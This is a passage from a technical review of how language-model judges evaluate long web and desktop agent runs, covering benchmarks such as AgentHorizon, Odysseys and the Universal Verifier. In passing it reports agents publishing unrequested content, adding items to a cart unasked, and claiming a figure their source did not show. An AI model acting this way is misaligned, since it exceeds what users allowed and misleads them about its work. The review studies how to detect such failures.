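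The loss is greater when a task has several requirements. If the evidence for each of three requirements lay at a random point in a 115-step run, the last 30 screenshots would contain all three only about 2% of the time. Random placement is a pessimistic assumption, because agents often finish on a page that shows much of the result.

A designer can keep more screenshots by shrinking them, but small text becomes harder to read. Wang and colleagues compared three settings that cost about the same.

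| Maximum number of screenshots | Resolution | Accuracy with GPT-5-mini | Accuracy with Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/4 | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

So few of these runs have more than 48 screenshots that the third setting adds almost no evidence to the second, so its lower accuracy comes almost entirely from the blurrier images. The same researchers also found that dropping screenshots did little harm on short runs. With a limit of eight screenshots, 61.9% of the runs lost some, but a GPT-5-mini judge was still right about 89.6% of them, compared with 90.8% under a limit of 48.

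*AgentHorizon* gave its direct judges one screenshot for each step, up to about 300, but each was only 512 by 332 pixels, about a twelfth of the pixels on an ordinary 1920 by 1080 screen. For models that could not accept so many images, it merged every four screenshots into one.

A judge that receives the whole trajectory still has to find the relevant parts, which Rosset and colleagues compare to finding a needle in a haystack. Their judge selects screenshots separately for each requirement. An agentic judge chooses what to open as it works, but it leaves most screenshots unopened. In *AgentHorizon*, where the median run has 121 steps, GPT-5.5 opened an average of 11.9 images per run and Claude Opus 4.7 opened 7.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30.2 but was no more accurate than GPT-5.5, so opening more images does not guarantee a better verdict.

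### More requirements and more near misses

A task with one requirement either succeeds or clearly fails. A task with twelve can fail because of one while the agent satisfies the other eleven. The OSWorld 2.0 scores given earlier, 20.6% for full completion and 54.8% for partial credit, indicate how much correct work failed runs contain. If full completion earns full credit, the failed runs earned an average of

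(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) = 43%

of the available credit.

These partly successful runs are harder to reject than runs with many faults. Suppose a judge overlooks each unmet requirement 30% of the time, independently of the others. It accepts 30% of runs with one unmet requirement, but only 2.7% (0.3³) of runs with three. As with the programmed conditions discussed earlier, each additional requirement also gives the judge another chance to misread satisfactory work and reject a successful run.

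Wang and colleagues found many cases where judges overlooked requirements. With Qwen2.5-VL as the judge's model, at least four of the five judge designs were wrong on each of 78 runs, and 71 of those errors were false positives. In 27 runs the judges missed a constraint, such as a requirement to find the nearest parking lot. In another 27 they accepted partly completed work. The results support the idea that judges miss requirements, but these phone tasks are short, so the results do not measure whether judges miss a larger share in longer runs.

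Requirements can also depend on one another. For example, an agent might need to check flights, hotel vacancies and a conference programme before choosing travel dates. If it misreads the programme, its later bookings may be consistent with one another but wrong for the user.

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied dependencies and vague requests in workflows made of software tool calls. Each of their 3,808 records contains a workplace request, 8 to 19 available tools and a correct sequence of calls. A language model proposes a sequence, and a judge scores the choice of tools, the inputs to each tool, the order and the coverage of the request. A program scores the same four aspects by comparing the proposal with the correct sequence. Alignment measures how close the judge's scores are to the program's, with 100% meaning identical scores.

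The shape of the dependencies affected all the judges in a similar way. Workflows in which one result feeds several separate calls were the easiest to judge, while workflows that contain loops or must combine several results, as in the travel example, were the hardest.

Verma and colleagues made requests harder by making them more ambiguous while keeping the correct sequence of calls the same. Alignment was lower on hard requests than on easy ones for all 30 combinations of five proposing models and six judges. When Llama 3.3 70B proposed the calls and the judges did not see the correct sequence, average alignment fell from about 95% to 84%. The length of the correct sequence cannot explain this drop, since it did not change.

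Part of the drop may come from the proposing models, which made more errors on hard requests. When the judges weren't given the correct sequence, their prompt told them to give full marks by default, so more errors by the proposing model would produce more disagreement even if the judges were no worse at judging. This default had a larger effect for weaker proposing models. Changing it to half marks raised alignment on hard requests by 4.1 and 5.6 percentage points for the two weakest models, but by at most one point for the three strongest.

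The paper describes a ceiling of 77% to 82% on hard requests when judges do not see the correct sequence. Its full results range from 69% to 85%, depending mainly on which model proposed the calls. For any one proposing model, the six judges scored within five points of each other, so using a larger judge helped little. These results are useful evidence that ambiguity and dependencies can make judging harder, but they are weak evidence about long web runs because the judges assessed proposed calls, without screenshots or the results of actions.

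### Low success rates and precision

The example in the first section showed that an unchanged judge loses precision when successes are rare. In general, if π is the share of runs that truly succeeded, r is the judge's recall and f is its false positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.10 on every set of runs. The table shows its results for 1,000 runs at three success rates.

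| True success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision | Accuracy | Success rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 425 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 0.89 | 87.5% | 47.5% |
| 11% | about 94 of 110 | 89 of 890 | 0.51 | 89.5% | 18.3% |
| 6% | 51 of 60 | 94 of 940 | 0.35 | 89.7% | 14.5% |

Opus 4.6 succeeded on 11% of the hard Odysseys tasks. At that success rate, nearly half the runs this judge accepts are failures. Its accuracy still rises slightly, because most runs are failures and it classifies failures correctly more often than successes. To return to a precision of 0.89 with the same recall, the judge would have to reduce its false positive rate from 10% to about 1.2%.

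Success rates tend to fall as tasks get longer. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, GPT-5 succeeded on 43.6% of tasks that people could complete in at most five steps, 31.4% of those that took six to ten, and 14.1% of longer ones. Every model tested showed the same pattern, and none succeeded on more than 33.3% of the longest tasks.

A long run does not always mean a long task, because an agent that gets stuck may keep trying until it runs out of steps. *WorldBench* (2026) groups runs by the number of actions the agents actually took. Success generally declined with length for all nine models, especially once a run exceeded the usual length of a successful one. Rosset and colleagues found an extreme case in AgentRewardBench, where annotators had labelled 94% of the 707 runs that went over the step budget as failures. The last row of the table gives the corresponding success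 rate.

The share of runs that succeed can also make a lenient judge look better or worse. Sun and colleagues found that on WebArena runs, most of which had failed, a small, lenient model agreed with the official checker less often than a judge that rejected every run would have. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, most runs in their samples had succeeded, so accepting almost every run led to fewer errors.

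Recall and the false positive rate are therefore better measures than precision for testing whether length confuses a judge.

### AgentHorizon's swapped instructions

*AgentHorizon* tests judges on recordings made entirely by people, so the runs don't reflect agents' typical failures or success rates. Professional annotators worked on Windows, macOS and Linux, and 83% of the tasks use exactly two applications. The benchmark has 1,373 items from 166 hours of recordings. The median item has 121 steps and the longest has 358. Annotation and review took 7.15 hours per recording.

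Annotators wrote instructions in pairs that differ in one important requirement, then made a recording for each. A recording matched with its own instruction is a candidate success. Swapping the two instructions gives two failures, because each recording now shows competent work on a slightly different request. In the logo example, the swap matches the pentagon recording with the instruction to draw a triangle. After reviewers excluded many of the candidate successes, the benchmark had 523 successes and 850 failures.

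Failed agent runs are often longer than successful ones, so a judge could do fairly well by rejecting long runs. In this design, successes and failures come from the same collection of recordings and show equally competent work, so a judge can't infer much about the label from length or obvious confusion.

A control experiment tested whether the judge needed the instruction by giving Qwen 3.6 27B only the full screenshots and action log for each of 524 runs. The model called 519 of them successful (99.0%, though the paper's text says 98.9%) and rejected none of the 273 failures. Success has no clear definition without the instruction, so the high acceptance rate is not a mistake in the usual sense. The result shows that the failures look like finished work, and that the model can reject them only by comparing them with what the user wanted.

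Given the instruction and only the final screenshot, the same model had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than guessing. With the instruction and action log but no screenshots, it reached 57.7%. These results conflict with the common assumption, stated in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), that the final state usually contains critical evidence of completion, though both can be true for different runs. A final page may confirm that an agent booked a room, while the last screen of a two-application task may show only one of the applications. The swapped failures also differ from ordinary ones in that they all end in plausible work.

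To separate hard items from simple ones, the researchers had three open-weight models each judge every item eight times with tools. They classed an item as hard if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were correct. This gave 528 hard and 683 simple items, with another 162 reserved for developing judges.

### Direct and agentic judges

The table gives the main results on the hard subset. Each cell shows balanced accuracy, followed in brackets by the share of successes the judge accepted and the share of failures it rejected.

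| Model | Agentic judge, with tools | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% (71.8 / 90.0) | 68.6% (56.4 / 80.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% (65.6 / 89.7) | 77.4% (70.0 / 84.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0% (76.7 / 75.4) | – |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 70.4% (75.3 / 65.4) | 77.6% (93.8 / 61.5) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% (67.4 / 71.1) | 66.5% (85.9 / 47.2) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 64.6% (77.1 / 52.2) | 69.5% (95.2 / 43.9) |
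| Gemma 4 31B | 46.8% (61.7 / 31.9) | 60.1% (63.0 / 57.1) |

*AgentHorizon* tested eight models with and without tools. Tools helped four and hurt four, raising GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy by 12.3 points and lowering Qwen 3.6 27B's by 7.2. With this many items, the top score of 80.9% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so GPT-5.5's gain is clear, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is less certain.

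Direct and agentic judges differ in more than access to tools. Direct judges received reduced or merged screenshots, whereas agentic judges opened the image files they chose. The agentic judges also ran in different harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it has read. The harness matters greatly for some models. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in OpenAI's Codex and 70.4% in OpenCode, but only 51.2% in OpenHands, all below its score as a direct judge. GPT-5.5 did better with tools than as a direct judge in both harnesses tested, scoring 77.2% in OpenCode. The choice of harness therefore does not explain why tools helped one model and hurt the other.

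The selection of hard items might have put Qwen with tools at a disadvantage. One of the three models used to define the subset was an earlier Qwen model working as an agentic judge, so items that confuse Qwen with tools were more likely to be included. The same selection would favor Qwen with tools on the simple subset, but Qwen 3.6 27B still did better there without tools (96.0% versus 93.6%), so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

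Judges with similar balanced accuracy can make different errors. As direct judges, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same balanced accuracy, but Qwen wrongly accepted 38.5% of the failures and wrongly rejected 6.2% of the successes, while Gemini wrongly accepted 15.3% and wrongly rejected 30.0%. If 11% of runs succeeded and each judge's error rates stayed the same, Qwen's precision would be 0.23 and that of GPT-5.5 with tools would be 0.47. Both figures are probably too low for ordinary runs, because real agents' failures should often be easier to recognise than these near misses.

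*AgentHorizon* also asked judges to name the type of failure. A critical mistake means the run missed the main objective. A misunderstanding means the run followed a plausible but incorrect reading of the request and did no outside harm. A bad side effect means the run reached the goal but also did something harmful, risky or hard to undo. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a 195-step run that published changelog content nobody had requested.

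Side effects were the hardest type of failure to identify. With tools, GPT-5.5 correctly named 24.1% of them, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes and 72.9% of misunderstandings. Opus 4.7 named 12.1% of the side effects and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7.3%. These figures count only exact labels, so a judge that rejects a run for the wrong reason gets no credit. GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted about 30 of the 301 failures in the hard subset, which includes 107 runs with side effects. Even if all 30 had side effects, it rejected at least 72% of those 107 runs, but usually gave another type of failure as the reason.

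Side effects are a particular problem in long runs because they can occur at any step and a list of requested results doesn't cover them. A judge that searches only for evidence that the agent met each requirement may never open the screen that shows a side effect.

### Does length itself cause the errors?

Judges make many mistakes on the long runs in *AgentHorizon*, but the results don't show that length causes them. The benchmark has no short runs for comparison, and the paper does not report accuracy by number of steps. The hard and simple subsets come closest to a comparison, but they are defined by model errors, and their median lengths are almost equal, at 122 and 118 steps. Despite the similar lengths, GPT-5.5 with tools scored 92.6% on the simple subset and 80.9% on the hard one.

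The subsets differ much more in the type of failure. Critical mistakes make up 43% of the failures in the simple subset but only 16% in the hard one. Side effects rise from 22% to 36%, and misunderstandings from 35% to 47%. Among runs of around 120 steps, the subtlety of the failure appears to affect judging difficulty more than modest differences in length do. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the subsets based on the errors of three particular models.

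The constructed failures also limit how well the scores apply to web agents. People made the recordings, so there are few of the loops, stalls and crashes that make many agent failures obvious. The recordings also lack agent reasoning, which could mislead a judge with a false claim of success. Together, these differences could raise or lower the judges' accuracy.

Sun and colleagues measured accuracy by trajectory length, comparing the pooled verdicts of eight judges on OSWorld runs with those of the benchmark's checkers. Beyond 16 steps, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57, and what they call the false positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37. They argue that accuracy fell because the judges relied on the last five screenshots, which cannot confirm that an agent completed a long task.

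The result fits that explanation, but it also fits others. The reported false positive figures appear to be shares of all runs, not just failed ones. False positives made up 88% of all errors in this test. At an accuracy of 0.57, 43% of verdicts were wrong, and 88% of that is 38%, close to the reported 0.37. The same calculation for an accuracy of 0.76 gives 0.21. A share of all runs rises when failures become more common, even if the judge does not change. For example, a judge that accepts half of all failed runs would produce 0.20 if 40% of runs failed, and 0.37 if 74% did.

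Checker errors could also contribute. If OSWorld's checkers reject more valid solutions on long tasks, judges that correctly accept them will seem to get worse with length.

A further experiment by Sun and colleagues gives only limited support to their explanation. They varied the number of final screenshots from one to 16 on their own benchmark, and accuracy showed no trend. If missing screenshots were the main cause of errors, adding more should have raised accuracy. But the test combined short and long runs, and even 16 screenshots cover only a small part of a 100-step run.

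The GPT-4o judge in *AgentRewardBench* had much lower recall on WorkArena++ than on the shorter WorkArena tasks. A lower success rate on the longer tasks cannot explain this drop. But the longer tasks also combine several pieces of work, and the judge saw only the last page. The extra requirements or the missing pages could explain the drop even if length itself had no effect.

*AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that can inspect the agent's environment, reports that successful runs usually have fewer steps than failed ones. It therefore selects long successes and short failures so that a judge cannot use length as a clue. This makes the test fairer, but it does not show how the same judge performs as a run gets longer.

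*BabelJudge* (2026) describes a test that pads a correct sequence of tool calls with redundant, repeated steps and records how often a judge prefers the padded version to the original. This changes the length while keeping the useful work the same, which comes close to isolating the effect of length. But the test measures a preference between two sequences, not whether a judge still gives the correct pass or fail verdict on a long web run. None of these studies isolates the effect of length on that verdict.

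## Does judging each requirement separately work better than one overall verdict?

On Odysseys, a rubric judge agreed with people much more often than a whole-trajectory judge did. But the two judges also received different evidence, and people labelled the runs using the rubric judge's list of requirements, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from giving separate verdicts.

### How the Odysseys rubrics work

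Most Odysseys tasks are based on real browsing sessions. Jang and colleagues recruited 248 people in the US and UK, who labelled 2,380 sessions from their own Chrome histories, of which 696 passed screening. GPT-5.4 combined related sessions into 90 longer tasks, and the researchers wrote another 30 themselves. They also had GPT-5.4 expand sessions into 567 harder candidate tasks, and kept 80 of them.

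GPT-5.4 also wrote the rubric items and revised them when it reworded each task as a natural request. For the 80 harder tasks, it was told to write five to seven items, copy quantities exactly from the request, and leave out any deliverables, websites or tab counts that the user had not mentioned. The researchers checked every item themselves, and a language model with web search compared the verification instructions with the live sites.

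The judge is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models. It judges one requirement per call, and each call contains the request, that requirement, the full list of actions and every screenshot in order. The prompt tells the judge to ignore all other requirements and to accept a filter only if the screenshots show its effect.

This method uses a lot of computation because the judge rereads all of a run's screenshots for each of about six items, which comes to roughly 500 images for an average Opus 4.6 run.

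The project page by Jang and colleagues describes a slightly different rule, which counts an item as satisfied if any step satisfies it. An agent could then earn credit for putting the right product in a cart even if it later removed the product. The paper's prompt covers the trajectory as a whole but has no rule for work that a later step undoes.

### Agreement with people

Annotators reviewed 120 Opus 4.6 runs and marked whether the agent had satisfied each item. Jang and colleagues compared these labels with the rubric judge's verdicts and with those of WebJudge, the whole-trajectory judge from Online-Mind2Web.

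| Verdict | Kappa | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge, one verdict per run | 0.508 | 0.842 | 0.696 | 0.762 | 0.752 |
| Rubric judge, each item | 0.788 | 0.939 | 0.960 | 0.949 | 0.923 |
| Rubric judge, run passes if every item passes | 0.849 | 0.901 | 0.970 | 0.934 | 0.926 |

The middle row measures agreement on items, so only the other two rows compare verdicts on whole runs. The counts below are reconstructed, not published, but they reproduce every figure in those two rows.

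| | WebJudge | Rubric judge, all items |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 48 | 64 |
| False positives | 9 | 7 |
| False negatives | 21 | 2 |
| True negatives | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 121 | 121 |

Each column adds up to 121, and no number of correct verdicts out of 120 gives an accuracy of 0.752 or 0.926. The columns also imply 69 human successes for WebJudge and 66 for the rubric judge, so the two comparisons seem to use slightly different reference labels. This three-run difference is too small to explain the gap between the judges.

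Almost all of that gap comes from successful runs. WebJudge rejected 21 of 69 (30%), while the rubric judge rejected 2 of 66 (3%). The false positive rates were much closer, at 17% and 13%, and with so few failed runs that difference could easily be chance. The whole-trajectory judge therefore erred mainly by rejecting successful runs, which is surprising because the usual argument for separate verdicts is that a single verdict can overlook an unmet requirement and accept a failed run, as the judges in *AgentRewardBench* often did.

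An earlier draft by Jang and colleagues, which used 120 tasks, reported a kappa of 0.501 for WebJudge, compared with 0.705 for the rubric judge on single items and 0.717 on all items. The rubric judge was ahead in both versions, but its lead on whole runs grew from 0.22 in the draft to 0.34 in the later version, so we can be more confident that it leads than by how much.

### Other possible reasons for the gap

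The human labels favour the rubric judge because the annotators marked the same items that it used. If an item leaves out something the user wanted, the annotator and the judge will both ignore it and agree. WebJudge writes its own list of key points from the request, so some of its 21 rejections may be based on requirements that the rubric omitted. In a more neutral test, people would give an overall verdict based only on the request before seeing the items.

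The judges also received different evidence. WebJudge keeps only the screenshots it considers relevant, and its original design leaves out the agent's final answer. Odysseys tasks often require several open tabs and a written summary. A judge without evidence of these may reject a successful run, and rejecting successful runs was WebJudge's most common error.

The judge's model could also matter. Jang and colleagues say they used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for all their experiments, which may include the WebJudge comparison. In earlier tests on Online-Mind2Web, WebJudge was too lenient when it ran on GPT-4o and too strict when it ran on o4-mini. A different model might therefore have produced fewer false rejections on Odysseys.

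Finally, all the labelled runs came from one strong agent. By the reconstruction, the rubric judge passed 71 of the 121 runs (59%), compared with 44.5% of Opus 4.6's runs on the full benchmark, so the labelled sample has a higher share of successes. On the 109 hard tasks, the judge passed only 12 runs. If four of those were false positives, a third of the agent's score on hard tasks would be wrong, and the error would not be detectable from an overall kappa of 0.849.

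### WebGym's comparison with and without a rubric

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judge models on the same runs with and without a rubric, which removes some of these differences. WebGym is a collection of nearly 300,000 tasks for training web agents on live sites. GPT-4o wrote each task's rubric as groups of facts. The WebGym judge selects useful screenshots, checks the groups one by one, and passes only runs that satisfy every group.

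People labelled 80 runs across ten levels of difficulty. Adding the rubric raised accuracy and precision for all three judge models: GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 27B. But recall fell slightly for Qwen and more for GPT-4o, because some rubrics were too strict.

In one task, a user asked which food groups the Whole30 diet eliminates and why. Without the rubric, the judge accepted the answer. With it, the judge checked the foods and the reasons separately, and found that the screenshots confirmed the list of foods but not why the diet excludes each one. People had also labelled the run a failure.

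On Odysseys, the rubric judge accepted good runs that WebJudge had rejected, whereas in WebGym the rubric mainly helped judges reject bad runs. A rubric replaces the judge's own criteria for success with an explicit list, which could explain both results because it can make a lenient judge stricter and stop a strict judge from requiring extra evidence. Neither study tests this directly. Both also introduce the written list and the separate verdicts together. Giving a judge the full list but asking for one overall verdict would show how much the separate verdicts add.

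WebGym's result may not apply to runs of 80 steps, because even its hard tasks averaged only 11.9 steps. The test may also understate the loss of recall, because the researchers selected its 80 runs so that WebGym's own judge had accepted nearly half of them at each level. If that judge normally accepts fewer, the sample contains too few of its rejections.

Bai and colleagues think a language model that writes rubrics will almost inevitably make some of them too strict. One of their published rubrics shows how this could happen. The task is to find the highest-rated mover in Honolulu that can transport a vehicle and large appliances and offers virtual consultations. The user probably wants the highest-rated company among those that offer these services, but the rubric lists "mover is highest-rated" as a separate requirement. If the city's top-rated mover does not transport vehicles, a judge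 that reads each requirement literally would reject every answer.

### What happens when every item must pass

If a run passes only when the judge accepts every item, the judge's errors compound, just as they do when many programmed checks are combined. A judge that wrongly rejects 3% of satisfied items would reject 17% of perfect runs with six items and 31% of those with twelve, assuming its errors are independent.

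The rubric judge on Odysseys did much better than this. Its recall on single items was 0.960, so it wrongly rejected 4% of satisfied items. If its errors were independent, with six items per run, it would have rejected 22% of successful runs, or about 14 of the 66, but according to the reconstruction it rejected two.

The likely reason is that the judge's errors were concentrated in runs that had failed anyway. The 120 runs would have about 700 items in total. Jang and colleagues report 1,225 labelled pairs, but that is the number of items in all 200 tasks. The item-level figures imply that people considered about 75% of the 700 items satisfied, or roughly 525, and that the judge wrongly rejected about 21 of these. If the two successful runs that the judge rejected had one wrongly rejected item each, the other 19 errors must have been in failed runs, where they could not change the overall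 verdict. The judge would then have wrongly rejected about 0.5% of the satisfied items in successful runs and about 13% in failed ones.

This difference is plausible because a successful run often ends with a complete document and the right tabs open, so the evidence for most items is clear. In an unfinished run, an item may be partly satisfied, and the judge and the annotator may disagree about whether that is enough. But the pattern comes from one agent's runs, and a judge that made more errors on complete work would wrongly fail many more successful runs.

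Requiring every item to pass also prevents some false positives, but a trajectory that fails only one item can still pass if the judge wrongly accepts that item. Going by the item-level figures, the judge accepted about 19% of unsatisfied items. As agents improve, more of their failures may have only one unsatisfied item, so the false positive rate could rise even if the judge stays the same.

### GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 change places

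The choice of judge also changed the order of two leading agents on Odysseys. All the scores below are percentages.

| Agent | WebJudge | All items satisfied | Average share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 37.0 | 44.5 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 55.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0 | 31.0 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.5 | 10.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 18.0 | 13.5 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 18.3 | 10.7 | 42.9 |
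| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 9.5 | 6.5 | 28.5 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Sonnet 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by seven of 200 tasks under WebJudge, while GPT-5.4 led by five under the rubric judge. Either lead could be due to chance. In the earlier draft by Jang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 led under both methods. WebJudge passed about 48 GPT-5.4 runs on 120 tasks in the draft, but only 43 on 200 tasks in the later paper. Adding harder tasks cannot reduce the number of passes, so the runs or the judging must have changed too.

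In the table, WebJudge gave the three strongest agents scores 6 to 12 points lower than the rubric judge did, but it gave the five weaker ones higher scores. The human labels cover only Opus 4.6, so they cannot show which judge was right about the weaker agents. WebJudge may have accepted incomplete runs, or the rubric judge may have rejected successful ones.

These scores date from April 2026, and newer agents have since joined the leaderboard. In May, Russ Salakhutdinov, one of the benchmark's creators, announced that Microsoft's Webwright had taken first place, in a post listed on Backlist's *@rsalakhu* (2026) page. Webwright's code-driven runs may leave different records from the Opus 4.6 runs that people labelled.

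### MyPCBench reuses the method

*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) applied the same method to personal computer tasks. It simulates the computer of Michael Scott, a character from the television series *The Office*, with 17 web applications that contain his emails, bank transactions, travel bookings and other records. Its 184 tasks have 1,191 items, an average of 6.5 per task. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite again judges each item in a separate call, but the prompt adds a rule that an item fails if a later step undoes the work.

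The paper relies on the Odysseys comparison with people as evidence that the judge is reliable. That evidence may not fully apply to MyPCBench, where agents can also use a command line. Command-line use accounts for 24% of Opus 4.6's actions and 52% of GPT-5.5's. The judge receives one line of text per action and one screenshot per turn, so if an agent reads a file through the command line, the screenshots may not show what it found. Having people label these runs would show whether the judge handles them as well as ordinary browsing.

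Some items also require a particular route. In one run, Claude retrieved information about three projects by sending requests directly to the project tracker, and the judge failed the run because Claude never opened the projects on screen. This is fair if the user asked to see the projects, but not if the user only wanted the information. An execution-based checker that checks only the answer would accept either route. The researchers can build such checkers for many of these tasks because they control the applications and their databases.

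### What partial credit measures

Partial credit helps distinguish agents that rarely complete a task. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed few of the hard Odysseys tasks in full, but they satisfied an average of 53.2% and 33.8% of the items, respectively. Across all the tasks, Opus 4.6 still earned about 44% of the available credit in runs where it missed at least one item.

The credit an agent earns depends on how the rubric divides the work. In one task with the 200-step limit, Opus 4.6 opened seven or eight pages about clinical trials but never filled in the requested document, and it received zero on all seven items. In the knee surgeon task, by contrast, one of the six items is to create a spreadsheet with the right title and use it as the working document. Completing that item could earn an agent a sixth of the total credit, even if it never found a suitable surgeon.

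One mistake can also cause several items to fail. *MYPCBENCH* reports that items rarely fail in isolation, and that agents often stop before opening every application they need, which fails all the items that depend on the unopened applications. A run that satisfies half its items may therefore contain one serious mistake or several unrelated ones, and the average does not show which.

Odysseys gives every item in a task equal credit. On the knee surgeon task, an agent gets 83% whether it omits the final summary or fails to verify that the surgeons perform the right operations, although the second mistake matters far more to a patient. Most tasks in MyPCBench give some items more weight than others. Unequal weights can make partial scores more meaningful if they match what users value, but they don't affect whether a task counts as fully completed.

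Which agent ranks higher can also depend on whether partial or full scores are used. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Muse Spark 1.3 fully completed 39.25% of the tasks, compared with 33.33% for Claude Opus 5 at its "xhigh" effort setting. But Opus 5 had the higher partial score, 73.11% against 69.56%. Full completion matters more to someone who wants to use the result without checking it, while the partial score is more useful if a person will finish the work.

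### When the items miss the point

A run can satisfy every item without giving the user what they wanted. In the full request for the knee surgeon task, the user may need an operation and wants a shortlist of the best knee surgeons in New York City. The six items in the draft by Jang and colleagues cover the spreadsheet, the profile pages, evidence that each surgeon performs relevant procedures, the required details, the number of surgeons, and a summary of the hospitals that appear most often. None of them tests whether the surgeons are among the best. An agent could take the first ten qualified surgeons from a search and get full marks.

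This omission is understandable, because an item about the "best" surgeons would be hard to verify. Preferring requirements that a grader can check makes the verdicts more consistent, but it can leave out the quality of the result. The annotators used the same six items, so a high agreement rate would not reveal this problem.

Separate verdicts can also miss conflicts between parts of a result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, defines a good rubric partly by the independence of its criteria. Long web tasks are hard to divide into independent parts. Jang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 that at least 30% of the steps in a combined task should depend on the result of an earlier step, yet their judge considers each item alone.

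In the baseball trip, for example, one item requires an official game at each of the 30 stadiums. An itinerary could satisfy it with games in Boston and Seattle on the same afternoon. Another item could require enough travel time between games, but the rubric's writer would have to foresee the conflict. A general item on whether the whole plan works would cover more cases, but it would bring back the broad judgement that separate items avoid.

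## Can better selection of evidence make a judge reliable?

The Universal Verifier, one of the most elaborate judges for web agents, accepts few failed runs but still rejects about a third of successful ones. Rosset and colleagues built it at Microsoft Research in 2026. It scores runs against a rubric and looks for separate evidence for each requirement, whereas the Odysseys judge rereads every screenshot each time. The published tests do not isolate how much this selection of evidence contributes to the results.

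### How the Universal Verifier works

The verifier takes a request and a trajectory and works through these steps:

1. A language model writes the criteria from the request alone, before it receives any of the run, and gives each criterion a maximum number of points.
2. The model scores the criteria using only the agent's actions and text, without images.
3. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
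4. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots, and a model extracts the evidence from them.
5. The model uses this evidence to decide which conditional criteria apply and to correct any false assumptions in the rubric.
6. The model scores the criteria again with the evidence from the images. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence.
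7. A separate pass looks for side effects, which add to the deductions.
8. The model decides whether the user's goal was reached.

The relevance scores form a table with a row for each screenshot s_t and a column for each criterion c_i. If R_ti is the score in row t and column i, the evidence for criterion c_i is

S_i = the k screenshots with the highest R_ti.

WebJudge gives each screenshot a single score for the whole task, so evidence for one requirement can crowd out evidence for another. The Universal Verifier scores screenshots separately for each requirement and reserves places for each among the screenshots it selects. In one run, a user wanted to buy the best men's face wash, according to *GQ* or *Men's Health*, on Amazon. Screenshot 9 scored 10 for identifying the face wash and 0 for the purchase, while screenshot 13 scored 0 for identifying it and 10 for the purchase. When scores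 are tied, the verifier selects later screenshots, which usually show the more current state.

This method should work well when a page visibly confirms or contradicts a requirement. It may work less well when the evidence is that something is missing, such as the tick on a filter that was selected earlier, because a model that rates each page separately may rate that page as irrelevant.

Scoring without images helps expose invented claims. A model that sees the screenshots may find support for a statement the agent had no basis for making, so the verifier compares the scores produced with and without images and examines the differences. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the figure in the abstract it had opened was 2.8%.

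The side-effect pass can deduct points for actions that no rubric criterion covers. For example, one user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at Amazon and AutoZone, and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart.

### Faults in the rubric

Choosing better screenshots cannot make up for a rubric with the wrong criteria. Rosset and colleagues estimate informally that better rubrics alone produced about half of their improvement in kappa.

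Language models often add requirements that the user never stated. The paper calls these requirements phantom criteria. One user asked for a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then for songs on Spotify by any of the performers. The table shows how an early rubric and the revised one scored the same run.

| Criterion | Early rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Event name, date, time and venue | 2/3 | 2/3 |
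| Ticket price | 0/1 | – |
| Link to the event | 0/1 | – |
| List of performers | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Spotify search for a performer | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Three to five songs per performer searched | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Links to the songs or performer | 0/1 | – |
| Total | 5/9 (0.56) | 5/6 (0.83) |

The same run fails under the early rubric and passes under the revised one. The revised rubric drops three requirements that the user never mentioned, but it still requires three to five songs per performer, a number the user didn't specify either. An agent that found only two songs for a performer could lose a point.

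A rubric can also deduct points for the same error several times. In one task, the user asked for the net worth of the member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier deducts points for the wrong choice but not for the later search, because it scores each step by the information the agent had at the time. This avoids the problem *MYPCBENCH* reported, where one error causes a chain of failed rubric items.

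Some requirements apply only if the website offers what the user wants. One user asked for the cost of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi, or a report that no flights were available. The rubric assigned two points to running the search, seven to finding out whether direct flights existed, and four to the seat price. Direct flights existed, and the agent earned 10 of 13 points, losing three on the seat price. If there had been no direct flights, the verifier would have dropped the seat-price criterion, and the same search would have earned 9 of 9.

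The verifier writes the rubric before it receives the run because, when one call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, the model tended to write lenient criteria that matched what the agent had done.

### Separate process and outcome scores

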